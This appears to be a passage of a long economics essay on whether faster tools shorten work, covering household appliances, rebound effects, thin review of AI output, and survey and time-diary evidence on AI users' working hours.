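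If Mokyr is right, the usual story that machines saved time and rising standards absorbed it may be misleading. The campaign against germs was well under way before electric washers reached most homes. The sociologist Allison Daminger notes in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that nobody seems to have proved that appliances caused the rise in standards. If standards would have risen anyway, the machines spared women hours of work they would otherwise have had to do.

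Women in homes without machines worked no longer than women with modern conveniences. Ramey suggests that poorer families lived in smaller homes, ate monotonous food and put up with more dirt. Ramey also quotes a home economist who wrote in 1913 that being poor meant being dirty "as a matter of course". Better equipment seems to have made homes cleaner without shortening housewives' hours.

### Competition among parents

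Standards can also rise without a new machine. In *The Rug Rat Race*, Ramey and Ramey (2010) linked 13 American time-diary surveys from 1965 to 2008 and found that parents began spending much more time on childcare in the mid-1990s. Mothers with a college degree added over 9 hours a week, and those without one added over 4. They took the time from their own leisure. College-educated mothers had about 10 fewer hours of free time a week in 2008 than in 1975.

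Ramey and Ramey attribute much of this to competition for places at good colleges. Between 1990 and 2005 the number of recent high school graduates enrolled in college grew by 30%, but full-time freshman places at ten elite universities grew by less than 13%. In their model, colleges admit children in order of how much time their parents have spent preparing them, so when places are scarce, parents have to keep up with one another. But if every parent adds an hour a week, the order stays the same and no more children get in.

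They tested this by comparing the United States with Canada, where universities differ less in prestige and extracurricular activities don't count towards admission. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, less educated mothers in both countries added roughly 4 to 5 hours of childcare a week. College-educated mothers added almost 9 hours in the United States and only 1 in Canada. The Canadian figures include care of adult relatives, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is large.

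The economist Erik Hurst accepted the trends but disputed the explanation. In a comment published with the paper, he argued that nearly all of the recent difference between more and less educated parents came from households with young children, not from those with teenagers about to apply to college. He suggested that richer parents may simply choose to spend more time with their children. Ramey and Ramey replied that households with a toddler often contain older children too. They added that care of younger children wasn't driving the increase in the surveys that record it separately, which end in 2000. Competition for college also doesn't explain why less educated mothers in Canada added as many hours as those in the United States.

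### Which of the higher standards were worth having

Some of the extra housework saved lives. Infant mortality in Britain fell by more than two thirds between 1899 and 1942, before antibiotics were widely used. In an earlier paper, Mokyr and Stein concluded that households deserve much of the credit for longer lives, along with scientists, physicians and civil servants. Other historians give more weight to public sanitation and better nutrition, and nobody has measured how many lives the extra housework saved.

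Some of the cleaning was useless. Scientists of the period exaggerated the danger of household dust, and housewives sterilised pots and pans that only needed washing. As late as 1932, Good Housekeeping magazine explained how to disinfect picture frames. Mokyr thinks women probably did clean too much, but argues that this was understandable when a mistake could kill a child and doctors had no cure. He concedes that he can't show that they did, because historians don't know how much an hour of scrubbing improved health.

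Fear of infection is a poor explanation for why a housewife of the 1980s washed ten times as much laundry as her mother, because her mother would have been doing laundry around the time antibiotics arrived. Families presumably valued fresh sheets and a clean shirt every day. But the whole family enjoyed them while one person usually did the washing, so a household's choice of a higher standard doesn't show that it was worth the time to the woman who had to meet it.

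Appliances also made the work less exhausting, a benefit that the number of hours worked doesn't measure. Cowan says nobody who has tried to wash a sheet by hand would want to go back to the washboard.

The extra childcare is the hardest to judge. How clean a family's kitchen is doesn't depend on how much the neighbours clean theirs, but a child can get a scarce college place only if another child doesn't. If Ramey and Ramey are right about the cause, parents spent much of the added time cancelling out one another's efforts. Ramey and Ramey draw this conclusion too, but add that better-prepared children may benefit society in ways their parents don't consider.

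### Why hours fell after 1965

Ramey's conjectures about the sharp fall in housework between 1965 and 1975 ranged from frozen dinners to the women's movement. Women's paid work is another obvious candidate, since employed women did about 25 hours less housework a week than other women in 1965. But Ramey's averages imply that the share of women with jobs rose by only about seven percentage points over the decade. That shift would have lowered the average for all women by between one and two hours a week, while the actual fall was nearly nine. Most of the decline happened within each group, with women without jobs cutting their housework by 11 hours and women with jobs by 3. Paid work may have changed what everybody expected of wives, but it can't directly explain why women without jobs did less housework.

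Other people did not take over the work either. Men added only about an hour a week, and few families still had servants. The tasks must have become quicker, moved to factories and restaurants, or gone undone.

Most of the decline was in clothing care, cooking and washing up, which fits fairly well with prepared food and easy-care fabrics as explanations. Mokyr dates the widespread use of takeaway and pre-cooked food to the 1970s. However, Cowan reports that no-iron shirts and sheets at first added to the family wash, because households stopped sending them out to be cleaned. Time spent on clothing still fell, presumably because people no longer had to iron these items.

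Mokyr also suggests that antibiotics let families worry less about dirt. But antibiotics came into use after the Second World War, and housewives' hours hardly changed for another twenty years. Women may have kept cleaning as their mothers had taught them, which would explain the delay but is hard to test.

Moving a task out of the home shortened the housework week only when no other task grew to replace it. Between the 1920s and 1965, shopping, travel, household management and childcare took up almost all the time that town housewives saved on food and clothing. Over the next ten years none of these four took more time, and the week got shorter.

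Having a job seems to limit how far standards rise, though it can't explain the decline of the 1970s. Between 1975 and 2008, college-educated mothers who stayed at home increased their childcare by 16.3 hours a week, and those with jobs by 7.1. Among less educated mothers the gap was much smaller, with increases of 5.5 hours for those at home and 4.8 for those with jobs. Jobs may not account for the whole difference, because mothers who most wanted to spend time with their children may have been more likely to give up work. Still, college-educated mothers with jobs added about seven hours of childcare a week while their time was becoming more valuable to employers.

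## When does a faster tool shorten the work?

A tool that halves the time per item halves the total hours only if people want no more items than before. They usually want more, because each one takes less time. Economists measure this response as an elasticity. If the elasticity is e, people want about e% more items when the time per item falls by 1%.

Suppose the hours needed per item fall by a factor of k. People then want k^e times as many items, and each takes 1/k of the time, so

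new total hours = old total hours × k^(e − 1).

Total hours fall if the elasticity e is below 1, stay the same if it is exactly 1, and rise if it is above 1. With a tool that works four times as fast, an elasticity of 0.5 halves the hours and one of 1.5 doubles them. Laundry seems to have had an elasticity of about 1 for a generation, if Cowan is right that housewives washed ten times as much in roughly the same hours.

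Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives the same rule for whole industries, assuming that competition turns every gain in productivity into a lower price. Output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so making the cloth took more than three times as much labour. Population and incomes also grew, so lower prices explain only part of the rise in consumption. The number of production workers weaving cotton and synthetic cloth later fell, from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, partly because of imports.

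Bessen's main explanation is that elasticity falls as people's needs are met. VoxEU's *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment* describes how the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothes, so people bought much more cloth when it became cheaper. By the mid-twentieth century most people had full closets, and further price cuts raised demand much less. A surge in output soon after a tool arrives is therefore weak evidence of how working hours will later change.

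Computing may be following the same course. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud servers in 2013, while more recent studies of cloud computing mostly find values between 0.5 and 0.9. But the studies cover different customers and services, and demand for servers may not resemble demand for code or reports.

### The rebound effect

Energy economists have studied the same problem for decades. If a car needs half as much fuel per mile but its owner drives 20% further, fuel use falls by 40% instead of 50%. This loss of expected savings is the rebound effect, which *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) defines as

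rebound = (1 − actual reduction ÷ expected reduction) × 100%.

The car's rebound is 20%. If rebound exceeds 100%, an improvement in efficiency increases energy use, which economists call backfire. Direct rebound comes from using more of the service that became cheaper, and indirect rebound comes from changes in demand for other things, such as a flight bought with the money saved on petrol. Both direct and indirect rebound can use up saved working time.

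Backfire appears to be uncommon for energy. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2016) found little support for it in existing research, though they thought the effects on whole economies were poorly understood. Energy is an imperfect guide to AI, because a driver has only so many places to go, while a company may have a long list of software it wants to build.

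### Why Ramey sees no paradox in theory

The formula takes the time per item as given. In a household, the time per wash depends on how far the family lets machines replace its own labour, and Ramey built a model of this choice. A household divides its time between paid work, housework and leisure. It produces meals and clean clothes by combining appliances, which it rents at price q, with its own hours, each worth the wage w. Its best choice satisfies

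paid hours ÷ home hours = μ/ν + (1 + μ/ν) × (θ/(1 − θ))^ε × (w/q)^(ε − 1),

where μ and ν are the values it places on bought and home-made goods, and θ is the importance of appliances in housework. The key term is ε, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily appliances can replace hours. When appliances get cheaper, w/q rises. Hours then move from housework to paid work if ε is above 1, stay where they are if it equals 1, and move into housework if it is below 1.

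Cheaper appliances can increase the hours spent on housework because they make clean clothes cheaper, so the household wants more of them. If somebody still has to sort, hang and fold, more washing means more labour. Suppose a household works 60 hours a week, including 15 at home, values bought and home-made goods equally, and at first relies equally on appliances and labour for housework. If the price of appliances halves, housework falls to 10 hours when appliances easily replace labour (ε = 2) but rises to 17.6 when they don't (ε = 0.5).

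Ramey concludes that in theory "there is no 'Cowan Paradox'", because standard economics allows housework to rise, fall or stay the same when appliances arrive. But this also means the theory can't predict the outcome unless someone has measured ε, which Ramey presents as a reason to collect better data. The model also can't show whether people gain free time, because its equations hold leisure constant, so every hour cut from housework goes to paid work.

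### One working week with a faster tool

Suppose a worker spends four hours making each item and one hour reviewing it, so a 40-hour week yields eight items. AI then cuts the making time to one hour per item. The worker could use the saved time in several ways.

| | Items | Hours making | Hours reviewing | Review per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 8 | 32 | 8 | 1 hour |
| Same output, full week | 8 | 8 | 32 | 4 hours |
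| Same review per item, full week | 20 | 20 | 20 | 1 hour |
| Same hours making and reviewing | 32 | 32 | 8 | 15 minutes |
| Same review per item, e = 0.5 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 12.6 | 1 hour |

In the last row, the time per item falls from five hours to two, so k is 2.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, output rises to 8 × 2.5^0.5, or about 12.6 items, which take 25.3 hours and leave almost 15. If output had stayed at eight, 24 hours would have been left, so the rebound is 39%. Spending all the leftover time on review would bring review to about two hours and ten minutes per item, more than twice as much as before AI.

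The rows with 20 and 32 items both fill a 40-hour week, so total hours haven't changed and the elasticity is 1 in both. But each item gets four times as much review in the 20-item row as in the 32-item row. Knowing how demand responds to a faster tool therefore isn't enough to predict how carefully people will check its output, because the number of items and the depth of review are separate choices, limited only by the hours available.

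Those hours matter most when demand is strong. With an elasticity of 1.5 and one-hour reviews, the worker would need to make almost 32 items, which would take 63 hours. If the week stays at 40 hours and the worker still makes them all, about 16 minutes remain to review each one, so backfire shortens reviews instead of lengthening the week.

Economic models can also support the optimistic case. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, describes a product whose parts' qualities multiply, so one bad part spoils the rest. A worker whose tasks are partly automated puts the freed time into the remaining ones. This resembles the row with four-hour reviews, but it depends on the worker spending the freed time on the same product, and an employer may prefer more products.

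In the model in *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026), workers who become more skilled at a task spend a larger share of their time on it if their tasks are good substitutes for one another, and a smaller share if the job needs all of them. A tool that helps workers make items faster should have a similar effect. Time should move towards reviewing if a company won't accept an item without a proper review, and towards making items if it will accept more of them in place of better-checked ones.

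### Why thin review is tempting

Cutting review from an hour to 15 minutes raises the worker's output from 20 items to 32, a 60% increase that a manager can see the same week. Any errors appear later, and often someone else has to deal with them.

Lijo has a model that shows how much this matters. If an item contains an error, a person checking it takes κ minutes on average to find it. Fixing it then takes R minutes, while an error that escapes costs c minutes later. If a fraction q of items contain errors, the checking time that minimises total cost is

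κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R).

Checking isn't worth the time when the error rate is below a threshold, q†. Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes, fixing it takes 10, and an error that gets through wastes 600. Then q† is 0.85%, and if a tenth of items have errors, the worker should check each for about 12 minutes. But if the worker loses only 60 of those 600 minutes, q† rises to 10% and checking is no longer worth the worker's time. The share of finished items with errors then rises from 0.85% to 10%, even though the worker hasn't misjudged anything.

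*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result by giving the worker and the institution different stakes. In its example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. A worker of middling efficiency who is poor at spotting AI errors saves 2.5 units of effort by handing over a task without checking, and has an expected loss of 1.4 from the AI's mistakes. The institution has almost twice as much at stake in each task and counts only 30% of the saved effort as its own gain, so it gains 0.75 units and loses 2.6. Small differences in ability can also move a worker from careful checking to none.

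Both models use invented numbers, so they can show that thin review may be rational but not how common it is. They also leave out professional pride and fear of blame, which may make workers check more than the models predict.

### When someone else does the reviewing

In the worked example, the person who saves time making things can spend it on review. In many workplaces, though, one person saves the time and someone else does the reviewing.

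Suppose a team has four makers and one reviewer, each working 40 hours a week. Each item takes four hours to make and one hour to review properly, so the team finishes 40 items a week. AI again cuts making time to one hour per item. If demand has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to making time, output doubles to 80 items. The makers now need only 80 hours instead of 160, but reviewing every item properly would also take 80 hours, and the reviewer has 40.

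The makers' total hours change by a factor of k^(e − 1), but the reviewer's workload changes by a factor of k^e, so it grows whenever people want more items. The team as a whole has saved enough time for two makers and two reviewers to produce and check all 80 items, leaving the fifth person free. This works only if some of the makers can review and the company lets them.

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model what happens when work queues for a team's attention. AI reduces the team's total workload only if

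review time + probability an error escapes × time to repair it

is less than the time to do the task by hand. Even then, waiting times can grow, because a few escaped errors take so long to repair that they hold up everything behind them. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, it takes half an hour of review, plus more than two hours of repair in 15% of cases, or 51 minutes on average. For a team whose manual work would fill half its time, their formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 with it. AI shortens the queue only when manual work would fill more than about 76% of the team's time.

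They also find that busy reviewers should check less. Time spent on one draft delays every other task, so a reviewer weighing delays against errors will examine only the riskier drafts. In one simulation, risky drafts became more common and the queue grew, which raised the risk of error at which checking was worthwhile from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer would therefore check a draft with a 25% chance of error in the quieter period but not in the busier one. The model assumes that tasks arrive at a fixed rate, however quick they become to do. If AI also increases the number of tasks, the pressure on reviewers will be worse than in these examples.

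When AI makes work easier to produce, oversight can become harder even if the number of items doesn't rise. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models a journal whose editor can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good the researcher is. Ambitious papers used to take a lot of work, which discouraged weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones. Once AI reduces that work, the editor has to demand even more ambitious papers to tell researchers apart, and these take longer to review. Eventually the editor treats researchers more alike, and more scrutiny goes to weak work. Reviewers see that their time achieves less and may offer less of it. Past some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and can fall.

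In Achim's model, making research easier to produce can reduce verified knowledge only if the editor can't observe how good researchers are. An engineer who reviews the same colleagues every week probably knows more about whose work needs care than an editor does, so the argument fits journals better than code review. Achim also assumes that AI doesn't make reviewing easier, and notes that society may still gain overall because research takes fewer resources to produce.

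Other models of peer review suggest that the damage can become self-sustaining. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which heavier workloads push reviewers towards superficial assessment, which rewards authors for papers that merely look complete. Under the same rules, a community can end up either in this state or in one where reviewers carefully assess exploratory work, depending on where it starts. Temporary help for reviewers could therefore have lasting benefits if it is large enough to move the community from the first state to the second.

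### Is human verification the limit on AI's usefulness?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument to the whole economy. Automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. Verifying it depends on people:

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result becomes clear ÷ expert's experience.

A compiler reveals some programming errors in milliseconds, while it may take years to learn whether an investment was sound. In Catalini and colleagues' model, AI's work adds to output only where automation costs less than human labour and verification costs less than the task's budget for it. Companies may deploy AI on other tasks too, because they gain while others bear much of the risk. The researchers expect the number of such tasks to grow. They also worry that automating junior work will leave fewer people with the experience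 to verify AI's work.

Their assumption that unverified work adds nothing to output is too strong. Correct code is useful even if nobody has read it, and in Lijo's model, skipping checks makes sense when errors are rare or minor enough. Verification tightly limits output only where errors are frequent or serious.

The claim that human verification will remain scarce is also partly a matter of definition. Once people automate a check, for example as a software test, Catalini and colleagues count it as execution instead of verification, so only the checks that need a person still count as verification. Their equations don't determine how much of that work will remain, which is an empirical question.

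In mathematics, AI can save a lot of work even when verification is the slowest step. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes how researchers used AI models to settle a question about a machine-learning method after it had been open for nearly 15 years. Reviewing the argument took them longer than producing it with the models, but they judged that it was still far less work than finding a proof from scratch. This is one successful project, and it doesn't include the time other teams may have spent reviewing arguments that turned out to be wrong.

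### When AI also speeds up review

Most of these models hold the time human review takes fixed, but AI can help reviewers too. If it cut review in the worked example from an hour to 15 minutes without letting more errors through, the worker could make and properly check 32 items a week. A worker who rushed each review in 15 minutes would also produce 32 items, so no one could tell the two apart from a record of their hours.

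Lijo's model suggests that faster checking improves quality more than better drafts do. In the example with a 10% error rate, switching to an AI with a 1% error rate would cut checking from 12 minutes to less than one, but 0.85% of finished items would still contain errors because the worker would respond by checking less. With the error rate still at 10%, halving the time needed to find an error would cut checking to about 8 minutes and also halve the share of finished items with errors. The exact results depend on how quickly checking finds errors and on the worker knowing the true error rate.

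Lijo tested the second condition on an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. It also tended to check everything or nothing, whereas the formula predicts a gradual change. The experiment used a single AI model, so it doesn't show how people would behave.

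Easier reviewing can also attract people who put in less effort. In the peer-review model in *Buying the Right to Monitor* (2026), AI makes it easy to write a plausible report without reading closely, so more people agree to review but their average effort falls. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) applies the idea of rebound to machine checking, suggesting that if evaluation becomes cheap enough, organisations may evaluate many things they previously left alone. Routine checks could become plentiful while checks that need context or carry high stakes stay scarce.

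Whether faster review relieves reviewers depends on how quickly the work grows. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) models how the load on reviewers changes from year to year. If outputs grow by 50% a year and AI cuts the time per review by 10% a year, the load still grows by 35% a year. A team that starts with twice the capacity it needs would have none to spare in a little over two years. To keep the load steady, the time per review would have to fall by a third every year.

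## Do people who use AI work fewer hours?

Most workers who use AI say it saves them time, usually a few hours a week or less. Yet researchers who recorded how long people worked have found longer days among AI users and in jobs suited to AI. Both findings can be true, since someone who finishes each task sooner may take on more tasks and go home later. But the longer hours may also reflect differences between people or jobs that have nothing to do with AI.

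### What workers say they save

In November 2024 the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming asked American workers who had used generative AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed without it "to complete the same amount of work". The answers averaged 5.4% of users' working hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. The researchers later revised their 2024 results because the order of the survey questions had changed, so these figures are only a rough guide.

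The question measures time saved, which doesn't show whether people worked fewer hours. Someone who worked 40 hours with AI would not necessarily have worked 42 without it. Many people might instead have done less work in the same hours, in which case AI raised their output and gave them no time back.

The U.S. Census Bureau asked almost the same question in March 2026. *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that 55% of workers had used AI on the job for at least one of 11 tasks, and 70% of those had used it in the previous week. Among these recent users, 31% said AI saved them one to two hours, 15% said three to four, and 15% said more than four. A quarter said they saved less than an hour, 10% said they saved no time, and 3% said they needed extra time.

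These savings are no larger than in 2024, even though AI has improved a great deal since then. About 41% of recent users reported saving at least three hours in the 2024 survey, compared with 30% in 2026. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, partly because the Census Bureau's definition of AI also covered tools such as voice recognition. The mix of users also changed, as recent users rose from about 22% of workers in 2024 to 39% in 2026, and people who took up AI later may have had less use for it. If so, the average saving per user could fall even if every existing user saved more each year.

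A Northeastern University survey of 20,275 American workers in the summer of 2026 gives much higher figures for time saved (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, *AI and Time at Work*, 2026). A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them at least an hour a week. Nine percent said it saved them at least eight hours, and they accounted for over half of all the hours saved. The Census figures imply that only about 6% of workers had saved more than four hours. The few months between the surveys are unlikely to explain the gap. Lazer and colleagues recruited people online instead of drawing them at random, which may have attracted heavy users of AI. Respondents may also be bad at imagining how their week would have gone without AI.

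If savings are this concentrated, the average is a poor guide to what the typical worker saves, and it matters a great deal whether the few who save a whole day also do the reviewing. The evidence on whether they do is mixed. Lazer and colleagues found that savings rose with seniority, education and income. Savings also varied by industry, with 74% of workers in information and technology saying AI saved them at least an hour a week, compared with 26% in health care and social assistance. But among Korean AI users, Suh and Oh found that experienced workers saved less. Among otherwise similar people, 20 more years of experience went with a saving 1.9 percentage points smaller. The two results are compatible, because the American figures include people who don't use AI, and senior staff may use it more often but gain less when they do. If experienced staff do the reviewing, the Korean pattern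 would leave them with less saved time than the colleagues whose work they check.

### Did Korean workers take the time as leisure?

Suh and Oh, who work at the Bank of Korea, tried to find out what happened to the time people saved. In their survey, 51.8% of workers had used generative AI for work, and 37.4% had done so in the previous week. Working time fell by 3.8% among these recent users and by 1.4% across all workers, the same as the American estimate.

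Each respondent gave their total weekly hours and then the hours they actually worked, leaving out breaks and idle time. They picked their main tasks from a list and estimated how AI had changed the time each one took. Suh and Oh measured output by asking people to rate their current output on a scale where their output before AI was 100. About half of the users saved almost no time, while a few saved more than 20% and some said AI had made them slower. A single task accounted for about 70% of the average user's saving, so AI seems to have sped up particular tasks, such as data analysis, much more than whole jobs.

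The near-zero correlation between time saved and output doesn't show that workers took the time as leisure, because the correlation would also be near zero if AI had raised everyone's output by the same amount, however much time each person saved.

Suh and Oh's better evidence is that users spent a greater share of their time at work on leisure, an increase of 1.3 percentage points. But this increase looks too small to account for all the time saved. Suppose someone is at work for 40 hours a week and actively works for 34 of them. Cutting the 34 hours by 3.8% saves about 78 minutes, but the extra leisure is 1.3% of 40 hours, or about 31 minutes. The other 47 minutes might have gone into shorter days, or people's estimates might be inconsistent.

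### Time diaries before and after ChatGPT

*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used time diaries from the American Time Use Survey from 2004 to 2023 to study whether people in jobs exposed to AI worked longer. A job is exposed if AI could help with or take over its tasks. The diaries don't require anyone to imagine a week without AI, but the survey doesn't record whether anyone used it.

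The paper contains two analyses that are easy to confuse. One compares diaries from 2022 with diaries from 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues ranked occupations from 1 to 100 using an existing score, for which a language model had judged which tasks people could do better with ChatGPT. They then estimated

weekly hours = β × exposure rank (counted only in 2023) + other influences,

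where the other influences include age, sex, education, family and occupation, as well as yearly changes in each state and industry. In the version of December 2025, β is 0.075. A worker in an occupation ranked 75th therefore gained 50 × 0.075 = 3.75 hours a week relative to one in an occupation ranked 25th. Leisure fell by 3.85 hours.

This is a very large effect for the first year of a new tool. It amounts to more than a tenth of the sample's average working week of 35.2 hours. Only 28% of American workers used generative AI at work in August 2024, according to the St. Louis Fed. Suppose that in 2023 the share of users was 30 percentage points higher in the more exposed occupation than in the less exposed one. If only the users worked longer, each would have had to add 12.5 hours a week, which is hard to believe. AI could also have lengthened other people's days, for example if their employers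 came to expect more, but it would have had to do so very quickly.

Jobs that score highly may have changed in other ways in 2023, such as how often people worked from home. A comparison of two years can't show whether hours in these jobs were already rising. The researchers also multiply each one-day diary by seven to get a weekly figure, so the data are noisy.

The other analysis covers all twenty years and 124,385 people. Here Jiang and colleagues measured exposure by having a language model compare each occupation's tasks with about 9,000 of the most cited AI patents. The same step up the ranking, from 25th place to 75th, was associated with 2.25 more hours of work and 1.55 fewer hours of leisure a week.

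Much of that difference probably has little to do with AI. The most exposed occupations include managers of computer systems and management analysts, while the least exposed include dancers, barbers and meat packers. Managers may work longer than barbers for many reasons. When Jiang and colleagues compared each occupation with itself over time, the increase halved to 1.15 hours. This figure is more credible, but it may reflect computing in general rather than AI. The prominent patents in the sample include Microsoft's for completing text automatically (2002), Apple's for multi-touch gestures (2013), and one for a doorbell that communicates with its owner (2015).

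Both analyses leave out the technology industry, because Jiang and colleagues wanted to study workers who use AI rather than those who invent it. So the results don't cover the companies where AI has probably changed working life the most.

### Why AI might lengthen the working week

Jiang and colleagues explain their results with a standard economic model of an employer and an employee. The employee works more when an extra hour produces more, or when the employer can observe effort more accurately. The employee works less when they share in the gains from a new technology and can afford more leisure.

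Several of their findings fit this model. Hours rose most in occupations where AI mainly complements people instead of replacing them, and hourly wages were higher there too. After many jobs went remote in 2020, hours rose more in those most exposed to AI monitoring. Hours also rose more where employers dominated local hiring, and where strong competition forced companies to pass their gains on to customers. People don't seem to have been covering for colleagues who had lost their jobs, because AI exposure had no clear relationship with employment.

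If the explanation is right, demand for what these workers produce grew so much that working faster increased their hours, which is the strongest form of the rebound effect. But there seems to be a limit, because in the ChatGPT comparison hours rose only in occupations where people had been working fewer than 45 hours a week.

The American and Korean results differ in part because they measure different things. A Korean worker who finishes early and reads the news at their desk does less active work but is still at the office. The American researchers leave out time that people describe as relaxing or socialising on the job, but someone keeping a diary may well record the whole afternoon as work. More leisure at work could therefore explain why the diaries show no fall in hours, but not why they show a rise of almost four hours.

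### Exposure is a poor guide to use

By 2026 researchers could check how well exposure scores predict who uses AI. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed American workers four times between August 2025 and May 2026. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did, and which of those they did with AI.

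The best of several well-known scores explained 53% of the differences in AI use between occupations, and others explained far less. One score implied that 54% of receptionists and information clerks would use AI, but only 8% did. It implied that 20% of construction equipment operators would, but 61% did. Even a perfect score for each occupation would poorly predict which individuals use AI, since occupation explained less than a fifth of the variation in who used it.

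Bick and colleagues tested different scores from the one that Jiang and colleagues used for ChatGPT, but that one probably has a similar problem. That problem doesn't refute the diary result. If AI makes users work longer, a crude measure of who uses it would normally make the effect look smaller than it is. But exposure scores also separate desk jobs from manual ones, so anything else that lengthened desk workers' hours would look like an effect of AI.

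### Do heavy users work 90 minutes longer a day?

In November 2026 several news outlets reported that AI users worked up to 90 minutes longer a day than non-users. One of the reports, *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026), appeared on the news site Futurism and credited an earlier article in Gizmodo. The figure comes from a company announcement, ActivTrak's *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026). ActivTrak sells software for monitoring employees and tools for measuring the effect of AI on work, so it benefits when employers worry about that effect.

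Tech Times' *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier* (2026) reports that ActivTrak analysed the computer activity of 9,140 people at 467 companies between April and September 2026. People who didn't use AI had an average workday of 7.6 hours, while the averages for AI users ranged from 8.4 to 9.1 hours. The 90-minute figure is the difference between 7.6 and 9.1 hours.

Wilkins describes these as active workdays and attributes the whole range to heavy users. According to Tech Times, they are workday spans, which may include breaks, and the range covers AI users in general. Someone who takes a long afternoon break and answers a few emails after dinner can have a long span without having worked more.

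Tech Times also points out that people who already work long days may be more likely to adopt AI. ActivTrak makes this problem worse by defining heavy users as people who spend more than 45 minutes a day on AI tools, in at least five sessions. Someone who works ten hours a day has more time to reach that threshold than someone who works six, even if both use AI at the same hourly rate. A long workday can therefore make someone count as a heavy user when AI did not lengthen their day.

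The best reason to doubt that AI explains the gap is the light users, who spend less than ten minutes a day on AI. If the range of 8.4 to 9.1 hours covers the averages of all the groups of users, as it appears to, light users' workdays are at least 48 minutes longer than those of non-users. Such brief use seems unlikely to add 48 minutes to the day. It is more likely that people who use AI even occasionally have different jobs or habits from people who never do.

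Other surveys also show that AI users differ from non-users. Suh and Oh found that Korean workers were 2.3 percentage points more likely to use AI for each ten extra hours they worked a week, and that more motivated workers were also more likely to use it. Bick and colleagues found that the tasks people did explained 11% of the variation in whether they used AI for a given task, while the tasks and the person together explained 44%, so some people use AI for almost everything and others for almost nothing. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that younger and less experienced workers were more likely to use ChatGPT, and women and lower earners were less likely to (cited in Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026, *The Household Impact of Generative AI*).

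Working hours probably can't explain the whole gap. If people's weekly hours typically differ from the average by about ten hours, the Korean figure would mean that users work roughly one hour a week more than non-users, or 11 minutes a day. The rest would have to come from other differences, such as occupation and motivation, or from AI itself. To separate these causes, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they started using AI and compare them with colleagues who hadn't started.

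ActivTrak's other figures have the same weakness. Heavy users did 18 minutes more work outside scheduled hours than non-users, but this work made up almost the same share of the day for both groups, at 32.3% and 31.9%. Heavy users' stretches of uninterrupted work averaged 37.8 minutes, compared with 48.2 for light users. If AI breaks up people's days, that would be bad for reviewing, which needs concentration. But people whose jobs involve constant interruptions may also use AI more often for quick answers.

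### AI use at home

Saved time can become free time more easily at home, where no employer can ask for more work. Blank and colleagues studied web browsing on home computers in more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. They estimate that adopting ChatGPT more than quadrupled the time a household spent on leisure sites, such as entertainment, but didn't change the time spent on productive activities such as education and job searches.

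Households that adopt ChatGPT may differ from others, just as heavy users at work do. Blank and colleagues therefore predicted adoption from what each household browsed in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Households that had spent more time on sites offering the kind of help a chatbot can give were more likely to adopt ChatGPT later. They assume that, after adjusting for income, age, region and broad browsing habits, the time spent on those sites in 2021 affected later leisure browsing only through ChatGPT use.

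That assumption has to hold almost perfectly, because the 2021 habits predict adoption only weakly. A household one standard deviation higher on the measure was just 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The method divides the difference in leisure browsing between households one standard deviation apart by this difference in adoption, so a gap of about 4% in leisure browsing is enough to produce an estimated fourfold increase. A slightly faster shift towards streaming video among higher-scoring households could account for the whole estimate.

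Even if the increase is real, the extra leisure time can't simply have come from productive browsing, because productive browsing didn't shrink. Blank and colleagues use a model to conclude that ChatGPT made productive tasks 76% to 176% more efficient. In effect, they take flat productive browsing and rising total browsing as a sign that people were getting more done per hour. But the data don't cover phones or anything people did away from a screen, so some of the extra leisure on the computer may have replaced television or videos people used to watch on their phones.

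Jiang and colleagues found that leisure shrank in jobs exposed to AI, mainly because people spent less time on things like relaxing, socialising and travelling. Screen time hardly changed. This finding about AI at work doesn't contradict the one about AI at home, because the same person could lose an evening with friends to a longer workday and still spend more time on the computer afterwards.

### Does any of the time go to review?

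None of these studies shows that AI has shortened the working week. People fairly consistently say that it saves them some time on particular tasks, but their estimates vary. The evidence that it lengthens the week is weaker than the headlines suggest, because it comes from comparing jobs that differ in many ways or people who chose whether to use AI. The diaries also end in 2023, when AI could do far less than it can now.

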